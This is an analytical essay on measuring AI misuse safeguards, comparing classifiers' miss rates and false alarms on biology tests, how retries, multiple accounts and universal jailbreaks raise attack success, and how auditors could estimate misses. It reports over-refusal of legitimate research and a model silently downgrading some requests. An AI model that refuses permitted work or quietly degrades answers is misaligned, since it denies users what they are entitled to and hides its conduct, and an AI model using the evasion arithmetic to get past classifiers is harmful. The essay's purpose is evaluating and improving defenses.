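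This is a good reason to demand miss rates from developers first. But it holds only if users can see when a classifier has acted, which they couldn't always do with Fable 5. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the model at first silently downgraded some requests related to advanced AI development. People complained after finding this in a 319-page safety document. A day after the launch, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make every such fallback visible. Without the document, a researcher who got a poor answer might have blamed the model.

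Users who do see their own false alarms still don't know the overall rate. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes excessive flagging as "an invisible cost on legitimate use". It reports tests of a filter called HERALD with four language models and seven sets of harmless prompts. The average false positive rate was between 1.1% and 1.4%, depending on the model. The rate was zero on the code set and on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but it reached 6.1% on a set of general instructions. A programmer who used the filter every day could therefore reasonably conclude that it never makes a mistake.

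Customer complaints can also lead a developer to let more harmful requests through, because the quickest way to reduce complaints is to raise the classifier's threshold. If the developer publishes the miss rate, outsiders can see whether this happened, but they also need the false positive rate to see what customers gained.

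## The case for reporting both rates together

SecureBio has measured both error rates for GPT-6 Astra's biology safeguards, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. The test, BioTIER (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), has 398 harmful prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts, and each one had to pass three rounds of expert review.

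| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (recall) | 82.9% (79% to 86%) | 66.2% (61% to 71%) |
| Harmless prompts answered (specificity) | 95.3% (91% to 98%) | 99% (96% to 99.8%) |
| Harmless prompts refused (false positive rate) | 4.7% (2% to 9%) | 1% (0.2% to 4%) |

OpenAI gives only the percentages. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that assume SecureBio used every prompt and that each prompt is an independent test. The figures combine the model's own refusals with the classifiers' blocks, so they describe the whole system.

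Either rate alone would give a misleading comparison of Astra and Sol. Astra's miss rate on harmful prompts is about half of Sol's (17.1% against 33.8%), but it refuses nearly five times as many harmless prompts.

Both rates are needed to judge how much a refusal or an answer reveals about a prompt. Recall divided by the false positive rate is about 18 for Astra and 66 for Sol, so a refusal from Sol is much stronger evidence that the prompt was harmful. But Astra is about 5.6 times as likely to answer a harmless prompt as a harmful one, compared with only 2.9 times for Sol, so a developer can more safely rely on Astra's answers. If one biology request in 40,000 is harmful, the expected-cost formula implies that Astra's extra refusals are worthwhile only if a miss is worse than about 8,900 false alarms.

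Sol's ratio of 66 depends on a 1% false positive rate, which is only one or two of 144 prompts. At the ends of its interval for false positives, the ratio could be 15 or nearly 300, and Astra's could be anywhere from 9 to 36. The difference in recall is too large to be chance, but the difference in the strength of a refusal as evidence may not be real. Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on the models in their paper, which evens out a model's randomness but doesn't add any new prompts. Measuring a 1% false positive rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 harmless prompts.

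Reporting both rates also helps distinguish a better safeguard from a stricter one. In a standard model, the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, with the distance between their centers measured in standard deviations. Better discrimination increases this distance, but making a classifier stricter by lowering its threshold does not. The distance is about 2.6 for Astra and 2.7 for Sol, so Astra's higher recall could come entirely from a stricter threshold. This conclusion is weak because Sol's false positive rate is uncertain, and the model may not fit a system with several layers well.

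### One version, one threshold

The two rates should be reported together only if they describe the same classifier at the same setting. If a developer published the Reflection AI classifier's recall at its lower threshold beside its false positive rate at the higher one, each number would be accurate, but no single threshold would produce both.

The model version and test date matter for the same reason. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on July 2. The share of harmful prompts refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed the same. Combining a recall figure from May with a false positive rate from July could therefore be as misleading as combining rates measured at two different thresholds.

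Gemini's change is also the best example of what a second rate adds. Its refusals rose by 28 points while its results on the harmless prompts hardly moved, which suggests that Google had not simply started blocking more of everything. Marshall and colleagues conclude that a developer can increase safety without making a model less useful. They are probably right, but even a small change on harmless prompts can matter. They report that all four models' results on these prompts stayed within about two percentage points, and if a model starts with a false positive rate of 1%, a rise of two points triples its false alarms.

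Across the study's 52 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest recall, refusing 96.4% of the harmful prompts, but it also refused 23.7% of the harmless ones. It was therefore only about four times as likely to refuse a harmful prompt as a harmless one. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly every harmless prompt but refused only 5.6% of the harmful ones.

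Other developers have started to report both rates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an answer rate of 97.2% on the harmless prompts, against 97.7% to 100% for the other models in its comparison. It also warns that a high refusal rate does not measure the harm done by refusing legitimate biology requests.

### Classifiers that do no better than chance

BioTIER measures a whole system, but a tester can run an open classifier by itself. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tests six of them on 33 disguised threats and 40 routine research tasks. The threats included pathogen genomes with their identity hidden and attempts to get around DNA order screening.

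| Classifier | Threats flagged | Routine tasks flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 of 33 (76%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 of 33 (24%) | 11 of 40 (28%) | 0.9 |
| Shieldstral, most aggressive threshold | 24% | More than half | Below 0.5 |

A classifier with a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 55% flags most of the tasks it is given, though the recall alone would look respectable in a system card. With so few tasks, even its small advantage over chance could be luck. If the ratio of recall to false positive rate is below 1, a flag makes a threat less likely. Shieldstral, a classifier from the French company Mistral, gave the routine tasks on average nearly fourteen times the score it gave the threats, and no choice of threshold can fix that.

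The test was harsh because the threats were built to look like ordinary research and most of the classifiers were made for general safety rather than biology. LatchBio also found that the classifiers were often right for the wrong reason, which a pair of error rates can't show. Llama Guard 4 flagged most of the threats it caught as "Code Interpreter Abuse", while its category for weapons such as anthrax came up 34 times on legitimate research and only three times on threats.

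A single combined score can't replace the two rates either. A classifier that flagged nothing would get 40 of the 73 tasks right, and Llama Guard 4, the best of the six, got 43. In its analysis of Grok 4.6, LatchBio ranked models by a weighted sum of threats refused and routine tasks completed, and put Grok first. That ranking is useful to people who agree with the weights, but anyone who thinks a miss is ten times worse than LatchBio assumed needs the two numbers in the sum.

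### What false alarms cost

The best evidence comes from attempts to test Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the company Vals AI scored the model in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the safeguards had flagged, the score was 93.18%, the second best of any model. When Vals AI counted every flagged question as a failure, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 ranked 94th.

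If both scores come from the same set of answers, the 37.6-point gap consists of questions that the safeguards flagged and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the safeguards flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. These were exam questions, so nearly all of those flags were presumably false alarms.

The two scores also show how much the harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. With the fallback, a user with a science question lost very little. But customers who connected to Fable 5 through its programming interface got only a refusal unless they turned the fallback on. Even with a fallback, false alarms may do more harm on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed by itself and 17.6% for those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

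Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question about biology and cybersecurity, but counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score on the Vals Index, the company's overall score, only from 75.14% to 74.92%. As with Anthropic's trigger rate, blocking every request in a field barely changes the overall figure if few requests come from that field.

Another of Fable 5's restrictions, on work to develop advanced AI models, was narrower still. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but someone who builds training systems for large models might run into it every day. The same can happen within biology. In LatchBio's test, five of the six classifiers flagged a project on malaria control and four flagged a diagnostic test for Ebola, apparently because of the names.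 A malaria researcher could therefore get far more false alarms than the average biologist.

In authorized red-teaming, defenders attack a system to find its weak points. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 7.4% of authorized red-teaming tasks with standard access and 76.9% with the access it gives to vetted defenders. A defender who hasn't been vetted therefore loses most of the model's usefulness for this work.

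Biologists have complained too. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who said in May 2026 that his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering was "one of frustration". One person's account doesn't show how common the problem is, and test scores don't show how much research people delayed or abandoned. Marshall and colleagues list the actual burden on scientists as a question for future work. The evidence so far shows that some users lose a great deal of access, but not what society loses as a result.

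### Whether false alarms lead to misses

When the pool of suspects is closed, wrongful exclusions can implicate an innocent person by elimination. A false alarm, however, can lead to a miss only by changing how people behave. This could happen in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

The exemption for vetted users is the best-documented example. OpenAI says it is expanding its access programs for these users because its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. False alarms have therefore led to looser safeguards for some people, which could let harmful requests through. OpenAI's threat model includes stolen accounts and vetted users who go beyond their approved work, and Marshall and colleagues add shared credentials and the difficulty of verifying intent. These are recognized risks, not known cases, and OpenAI continues to monitor exempt users.

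There is also good evidence of pressure to relax the safeguards. The day after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives and that it was working to reduce them "as fast as possible". Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, publicly called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The 85% cut in biology fallbacks followed two months later. But pressure to reduce false alarms doesn't have to increase misses, because a developer can respond with a better classifier. Safeguards can also weaken without any benefit to users. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on BioTIER's harmful prompts fell by 15 percentage points between May and July, while its answers to the harmless ones hardly changed.

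False positives could plausibly cause malicious accounts to be missed by overloading reviewers, though this is conjecture. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 accounts, 50 of them malicious, and the reviewers have time to read 2,000 chosen at random. They would find about ten of the 50. If the developer raised the threshold so that the classifier flagged only 4,000 accounts, 45 of them malicious, the same reviewers would find about 22, even though the classifier's miss rate would be higher. OpenAI does send some flagged accounts to human reviewers, but that doesn't show that the reviewers have more than they can handle. Automatic blocks also take effect without waiting for a reviewer, so a backlog would weaken only the investigation of accounts.

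Whether false alarms drive people to less guarded models is harder to assess. Such models exist. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 harmful prompts, and the best open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused only 47.1%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* warns that even the strictest safeguards offer little practical security while capable, permissive models are freely available. However, BioTIER doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so these figures are an upper limit on the dangerous help available.

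None of this shows that false alarms cause anyone to switch. If a frustrated vaccine researcher does switch to an open model, the switch itself doesn't give anyone a harmful answer. It could lead to a miss only indirectly, for example if developers noticed that caution was losing them customers and became less cautious. An attacker has a reason to switch after a correct block, and reducing false alarms would not remove that reason.

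### Would a published miss rate help attackers?

Developers reasonably worry that a published table of miss rates could show an attacker which model to try and which topics to ask about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced models, addresses this kind of problem in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The document divides information into what developers should publish, what they should share with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. High-level findings and results on public benchmarks normally belong in the public tier. Specific vulnerabilities belong in the private tier, at least until the developer fixes them or a set period passes, such as a year.

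An overall miss rate looks more like a high-level finding than a vulnerability. An attacker who knows that a classifier misses 19.4% of a difficult test set still doesn't know which requests it misses, and can find out whether a particular request works by sending it. A comparison between models is more useful to attackers, but they can make a rough one themselves with a few questions, and SecureBio already runs a public tracker of refusals.

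More detailed results are more dangerous to publish. Marshall and colleagues found that a single topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the harmful prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it. Naming the topic would have come close to telling attackers what to ask, so the researchers published the percentages and called the topic "CA-1". Readers learn that the safeguards have a serious gap, and developers who obtain the test can find out where it is.

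The objection that publishing error rates could help attackers applies only to the false negative rate. An attacker can't use a false positive rate to learn what gets through. OpenAI leaves out the false positive rate, so the risk of helping attackers can't explain its choice. A developer can also report both rates without revealing the threshold, as long as it uses the same threshold for both.

Some information does need a restricted audience, such as government testers. OpenAI describes the safeguards part of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report, which contains details that attackers could use. A government tester could receive the full report, including the prompts that got past the safeguards, the miss rate for each narrow topic and the rates at other thresholds. Such exchanges can be haphazard at present. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*,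 government officials improvised after Fable 5's release, passing on their concerns about its safeguards through informal channels.

Disclosing error rates to governments can't replace publishing them. A laboratory choosing between two models needs to know how often each will block its work, while a government may care much more about false negatives than about blocked research. Developers should publish both overall rates with their sample sizes, along with separate figures for broad fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and share the narrow topics only with people who can help fix them.

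### What existing guidance asks for

Official guidance in the United States is less specific. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from a body within NIST, advises developers to establish evidence that safeguards work before relying on them. It also recommends summarizing the expertise, resources and level of success of any red team that tries to get past the safeguards. Neither recommendation requires a miss rate or a false positive rate, so a developer could follow both by reporting that skilled attackers had failed, even if the safeguards also blocked every legitimate request from biologists. The draft does let developers limit the sharing of sensitive details to national security authorities, which is consistent with publishing the rates and restricting the details.

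The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers don't name either error rate. They would cover both if a developer used a public benchmark with harmful and harmless prompts, because the Forum wants results on public benchmarks reported in full. BioTIER may not count as a public benchmark because it is available only on request. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts biological safeguards by function but does not recommend a combination based on how well they work, since measuring that is still an open research problem.

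McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who are researchers outside the companies, go further and propose STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. They developed it with 23 experts, and it starts with chemistry and biology. Because STREAM covers what a model can do, it is more a precedent for reporting classifier errors than a rule about them.

The closest match is a June 2026 proposal by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report their safeguards' performance on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with false positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model. For Fable 5, this would have distinguished between customers who got an answer from Opus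 4.8 and those who got no answer.

Reporting GovAI's breakdown by risk category could reveal a secret weakness like CA-1, unless the categories are broad enough to hide it. The false positive rate doesn't have this problem, and it is easier to measure than the false negative rate. SecureBio already gives developers access to BioTIER's prompts, so OpenAI could run its classifiers by themselves on the 144 harmless prompts and publish the false positive rate next to their recall on the 398 harmful ones.

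## The case that fixed error rates mislead when users adapt

BioTIER's 398 harmful prompts are fixed, but a real person can read a safeguard's refusal, reword the request and try again. Some researchers therefore think that neither error rate describes the risk from a determined attacker, even if the developer publishes both.

Forensic examiners don't have the problem of evidence adapting to their answers. A criminal can adapt beforehand by wearing gloves or throwing away a gun, but a bullet already in the laboratory doesn't change in response to the examiner's answer. An error rate from a fixed sample therefore carries over to casework as long as the sample resembles casework. The closest equivalent to retrying would be a prosecutor showing the same two bullets to one examiner after another until someone declared a match. With a false positive rate of 1%, twenty independent examiners would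 produce at least one false match about 18% of the time. A court can ask how many examiners looked at the bullets, but an AI developer may not know how many accounts an attacker has used to retry a request.

### From one try to twenty

The recall that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 in biology implies a miss rate of 5.2%. Suppose every attempt has that chance of getting through, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then:

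1 − 0.948^n

At a 5.2% miss rate, someone who makes twenty independent attempts has about a 66% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. At the 19.4% miss rate for cybersecurity, five attempts would give the same chance. But if the first flag ends the account and the person can't open another, the chance stays at 5.2%. The risk at a given miss rate can therefore vary widely depending on what the developer does after a flag.

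OpenAI's practice falls in between, since it bans only some of the accounts it flags. A ban also works only if new accounts are hard to get. Someone with twenty accounts has twenty attempts, which brings the chance back to 66%.

The calculation unrealistically treats all requests as equally likely to get through. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) let this probability vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The table compares three invented cases with the same average miss rate. The middle case uses a beta distribution with its first parameter, α, set to 0.4, a value from one of Feng and colleagues' simulations.

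| How the chance varies between requests | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5.2% chance | 5.2% | 66% | 99.5% |
| Some requests have a much better chance than others | 5.2% | 42% | 66% |
| 5.2% of requests always get through and the rest never do | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

In the middle case, an attacker needs about 100 tries per request to get as many requests through as 20 tries would in the first case. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference. The chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially for any single request, but much more slowly when averaged over many requests, because the requests least likely to succeed make up a growing share of those left. In Feng and colleagues' model, the share of requests that have still not succeeded after N tries is roughly the share after n tries multiplied by (n/N)^α.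 In the middle case, that share is 34% after 100 tries and would be about 13% after 1,000.

With this formula, evaluators can publish success as a function of the number of attempts without running every attempt. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that attacks can change rank as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

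Such curves still depend on what counts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, drew 100 responses to each of a set of unchanged requests. Every request succeeded at least once when they judged the responses by keywords, but only half did when a language model judged them using stricter instructions.

All of this assumes that the attacker keeps drawing from the same pool of attempts and learns nothing. An attacker who adapts can do much better. According to *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study tested 12 defenses, most of which had let almost no attacks through in their original tests. Attacks designed around each defense then succeeded more than 90% of the time. This is the best evidence for distrusting a fixed test set, because the original figures may have been accurate for the attacks they covered.

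### Harms that take many answers

An attacker often needs more than one success. OpenAI says that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that it has placed safeguards along the whole chain. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a measure that suits this case better, counting an attack as successful only if several attempts all work.

Retrying weakens the protection that comes from needing a long chain of answers. If each request has a 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who needs ten answers has almost no chance of getting them all with one try at each. The chance rises to 1.5% with 20 tries at each and to 95% with 100. But collecting all ten would take about 190 requests on average, and the classifier would flag about 180 of them. A developer that watches accounts as well as single requests ought to notice.

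An attacker can avoid most of those flags with a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. A single one can get the whole chain of requests past the classifier, so several groups now measure how hard universal jailbreaks are to make.

### Measuring effort instead

Computer security has long used the term "work factor" for the effort an attacker must spend to break a system. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to apply the same idea to language models. They give the example of one model that complies with a harmful request at once and another that complies only on the tenth try. After ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% for both, although the second took ten times the effort.

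They measure effort by the amount of computation an attack uses, plot success against it, and find how much an attacker needs for half of the requests to succeed. The answer depends heavily on the attack. Extra safety training on a small Qwen model cut one attack's success rate within ten tries from 98% to 75%, but raised another's from 36% to 67%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that even a single attack's success can change a lot with its settings. They want researchers to report that variation, and how many requests get through with at least one version of the attack.

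Other groups measure how long a person takes to break a system's safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. Both would have failed a pass-or-fail test, but an expert needed ten minutes to break the first one's biology safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

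Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an early test on this scale, in which outsiders spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, because the estimate relies partly on testers' memories. In later work, Cunningham and colleagues count serious vulnerabilities per thousand test queries, so that a system doesn't look weaker just because more people attacked it. They count a vulnerability as serious if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions at least half as well as a model without safeguards would.

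An attacker's effort can also be measured in dollars. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using the nonprofit's automated toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every field tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no such jailbreak and put the cost at more than $14,000. FAR.AI points out that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another, so the capable model that is cheapest to jailbreak matters most. A single model's miss rate reflects neither the cost of an attack nor this switching.

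These figures apply to a particular attacker with particular tools. Government testers from AISI found broad cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6, whose recall it published. FAR.AI found none, but this doesn't contradict AISI's results, because AISI's testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which ordinary users can't, and OpenAI worked to fix what they reported. Once someone shares a working jailbreak, other attackers don't have to discover it themselves and may need only minutes.

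### Turning effort into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate risk from the time testers take to get harmful answers. Testers work through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers they obtain over time. The testers keep their accounts, but each time the system would have banned them, the developer adds the time that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks. If a tester would have triggered 20 bans and each new account takes five hours, the bans add 100 hours. The method therefore counts each ban as a delay, instead of assuming either unlimited retries or a permanent ban.

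The developer then estimates how long would-be attackers would persist. Suppose a weapons project takes 100 hours with an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards adds another 200. An attacker then needs 300 hours to reach the same chance of success that 100 hours would otherwise have given. If 40% of would-be attackers would persist for 100 hours but only 5% for 300, the safeguards stop seven in eight of those who would have completed the 100 hours.

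The estimate of persistence is the weak point, because nobody has good data on how long people who want to build weapons keep trying. Clymer and colleagues admit that their model's inputs are highly uncertain. They also say the method is hard to apply where a few requests can cause serious harm, because the attacker may finish before the developer can respond.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

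Some jailbreaks take little effort to find and do almost no harm. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in 2026 to separate these from dangerous ones. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last. Four axes determine the level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
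- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores on the four axes add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

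Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. By this rule, the jailbreak in the Amazon report on Fable 5 would presumably have been rated very low.

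The scale distinguishes between two kinds of jailbreak that a miss rate counts equally, as one miss each. But it applies only to jailbreaks that somebody has found and reported, so it can't measure how many others exist or how often harmful requests get through without a jailbreak.

### What fixed rates still do

AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. OpenAI's cybersecurity threat model includes moderately skilled people with few resources who attack poorly defended targets at random. Many of them may give up or go elsewhere after a refusal. The miss rate is the right measure for someone who tries only once, provided the test set resembles what such people ask.

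Fixed test sets are also better at detecting small changes between versions. On one of OpenAI's, GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals in biology were 1.5 percentage points less safe than GPT-5.5's. A red team would hardly notice a change that small, since luck alone could alter its result by far more. Fixed tests are also useful for checking repairs. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search succeeded on 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after the company's fixes. The fixes therefore worked against this jailbreak, though they may not work against the next one.

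Effort measures leave out false alarms, which is their most serious gap. A filter that blocks everything would be impossible to jailbreak and would top any ranking based on effort. When FAR.AI published its results in July 2026, Fable 5 still blocked almost all biology questions, so part of its strength in that field may have come from refusing nearly everyone. GPT-5.6 Sol got the same result on the leaderboard although it answered 99% of BioTIER's harmless prompts. Measuring the effort a jailbreak takes also wouldn't show what users gained when Anthropic cut biology fallbacks in August.

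Fixed error rates and measures of the effort needed to get past a classifier therefore complement each other. Effort deserves more weight for rare, catastrophic harms, because the people who could cause them are the most likely to persist. Fixed rates are more useful for casual misuse, for comparing versions of a classifier and for assessing how it affects harmless users. Cunningham and colleagues already report both the refusal rate on real traffic and the vulnerabilities that testers found.

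The measures also affect each other through account bans. Suppose a biologist sends 100 harmless requests and the false positive rate is 1%. If the first flag ends an account, the biologist has a 63% chance of losing it. Waiting for the third flag reduces that to 8%, but raises an attacker's chance of getting at least one answer from 5.2% to about 15%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a developer could give attackers fewer tries by banning at the first flag, and would wrongly remove only about 10% of such biologists.

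## Whether the miss rate can be measured

The 5.2% miss rate behind these calculations comes from a test set that OpenAI built, and nobody knows the rate for real traffic. People who get dangerous answers don't report them, and developers mostly review what their systems have already flagged. OpenAI, for example, may look more closely at an account that reaches a risk threshold in its monitoring, but an attacker whose requests all pass as harmless never reaches that threshold. Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias. If a hospital does biopsies only on patients whose scans looked suspicious, its records will show no missed cancers even if there were many.

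### One miss in 19 million requests

A developer could instead check a random sample of the requests that its classifier let through. If one request in a million is harmful and recall is 94.8%, about one in 19 million requests is a harmful one that the classifier missed. A person reading one request a minute would need about 160 working years to find a single miss. A language model could read much faster, but if it wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless requests, a person would have to sort through about 19,000 false alarms for each real miss.

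The auditors couldn't estimate the rate well from one miss either. To estimate it to within about 20%, they would need roughly 100 misses, which means checking 1.9 billion requests. Finding no misses in a smaller sample would be even weaker evidence. Auditors who checked a million unflagged requests would have a 37% chance of finding none even if the classifier had caught nothing.

Random samples do work for more common problems. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labeled the replies automatically. It estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. At that rate, a sample of a million turns would contain about 86 cases of harassment, but only one harmful biology request at the rate assumed here. OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare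 behavior. It also sampled only users who let it use their data to improve its models, and anyone planning an attack can presumably opt out.

### What a clean test can prove

Developers get around the rarity of harmful requests by testing the classifier on requests they already know to be harmful. If the miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of passing n tests without a miss is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence:

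p ≈ 3 / n

PCAST's limit of 3% after 100 error-free tests is an example of this rule. A system that refused all 398 of BioTIER's harmful prompts could have a miss rate as high as 0.75%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a miss. One miss in 3,000 raises the limit to 0.16%, and five raise it to 0.35%. Anthropic said that its new classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. To support that claim with 95% confidence, Anthropic would have needed about 300 independent attempts, all blocked.

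Test prompts are often far from independent. Suppose a developer writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times to get 3,000 prompts. If m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results, the prompts are worth this many independent tests:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If verdicts on versions of the same scenario have a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate after a test with no misses rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If all versions of a scenario always get the same verdict, the 3,000 prompts amount to 30 independent tests, and the limit is about 10%.

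In firearms studies, comparisons that involve the same gun are related in this way. The FBI and Ames researchers reported a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of 1.57% for their false positive rate on cartridge cases. Cuellar and colleagues point out that this interval ignores differences between the 37 guns used in those comparisons. When they allowed for these differences, the interval included rates of 18% and above. The study therefore can't rule out a rate of 18%, although that doesn't make such a rate likely.

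### Looking where misses are likely

Auditors of real traffic can find more misses by concentrating on requests that scored just below the threshold, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling afterward. If they read one in five requests in a band of scores, each miss they find there counts as five. In the invented example below, a service handles a billion requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the classifier misses 52. The auditors read 20,000 requests from each band.

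| Classifier score | Unflagged requests | Misses among them | Misses the auditors should expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 40 | 8 |
| Middling | 10 million | 10 | 0.02 |
| Low | About 990 million | 2 | 0.00004 |

The auditors would find about eight misses near the threshold and correctly infer that there were 40 there, but they would almost certainly overlook the other 12. If they happened to find one in the middle band, it would count as 500 misses and raise their estimate from 40 to 540. If they had instead read 60,000 requests at random, they would have expected to find only 0.003 misses.

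The method is therefore good at counting near misses but poor at counting requests that the classifier confidently rates as harmless, which are the kind a good jailbreak produces. Shieldstral scored routine biology tasks higher than threats, so auditors using this method would be searching among the routine tasks instead of the threats. Ranking requests by something other than the classifier's own score, such as a second classifier's score or the account's history, would help.

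Every request also needs some chance of selection, because no weighting can account for misses in traffic that nobody samples. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), makes a similar point about a system that Anthropic uses to catch misbehavior by Claude when the company's staff use it. The system largely skips steps where the model uses no tools, and Mowshowitz would give every output a small random chance of review. The system's second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. Counting only what passed both stages would have badly underestimated the number of real cases.

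### Two detectors and what neither can see

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works with two detectors of harmful requests. Suppose one finds 40, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The estimated total is:

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The 30 harmful requests that the second detector found can be used to test the first, which caught 24 of them, or 80%. If the first detector also caught 80% of all harmful requests, its 40 finds imply a total of 50. Together the detectors found 46 different requests, so both would have missed the other four.

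This works only if the second detector is equally likely to miss a harmful request whether or not the first missed it. Suppose both detectors missed another 50 harmful requests because of the same disguise. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate would still be 50, but the first detector's real recall would be 40% instead of 80%. If the detectors tended to catch different kinds of request, the overlap would be too small and the estimated total too high.

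OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 roughly show how large the bias can be, because the true number of harmful examples in a test set is known. The table assumes that OpenAI ran the prompt check and the answer check on the same examples and counted a conversation as caught if either flagged it.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks flagged it | 82.6% | 74.1% |
| Neither flagged it (the actual miss rate) | 5.2% | 19.4% |
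| Miss rate if the checks failed independently | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Miss rate that the overlap method would give | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |

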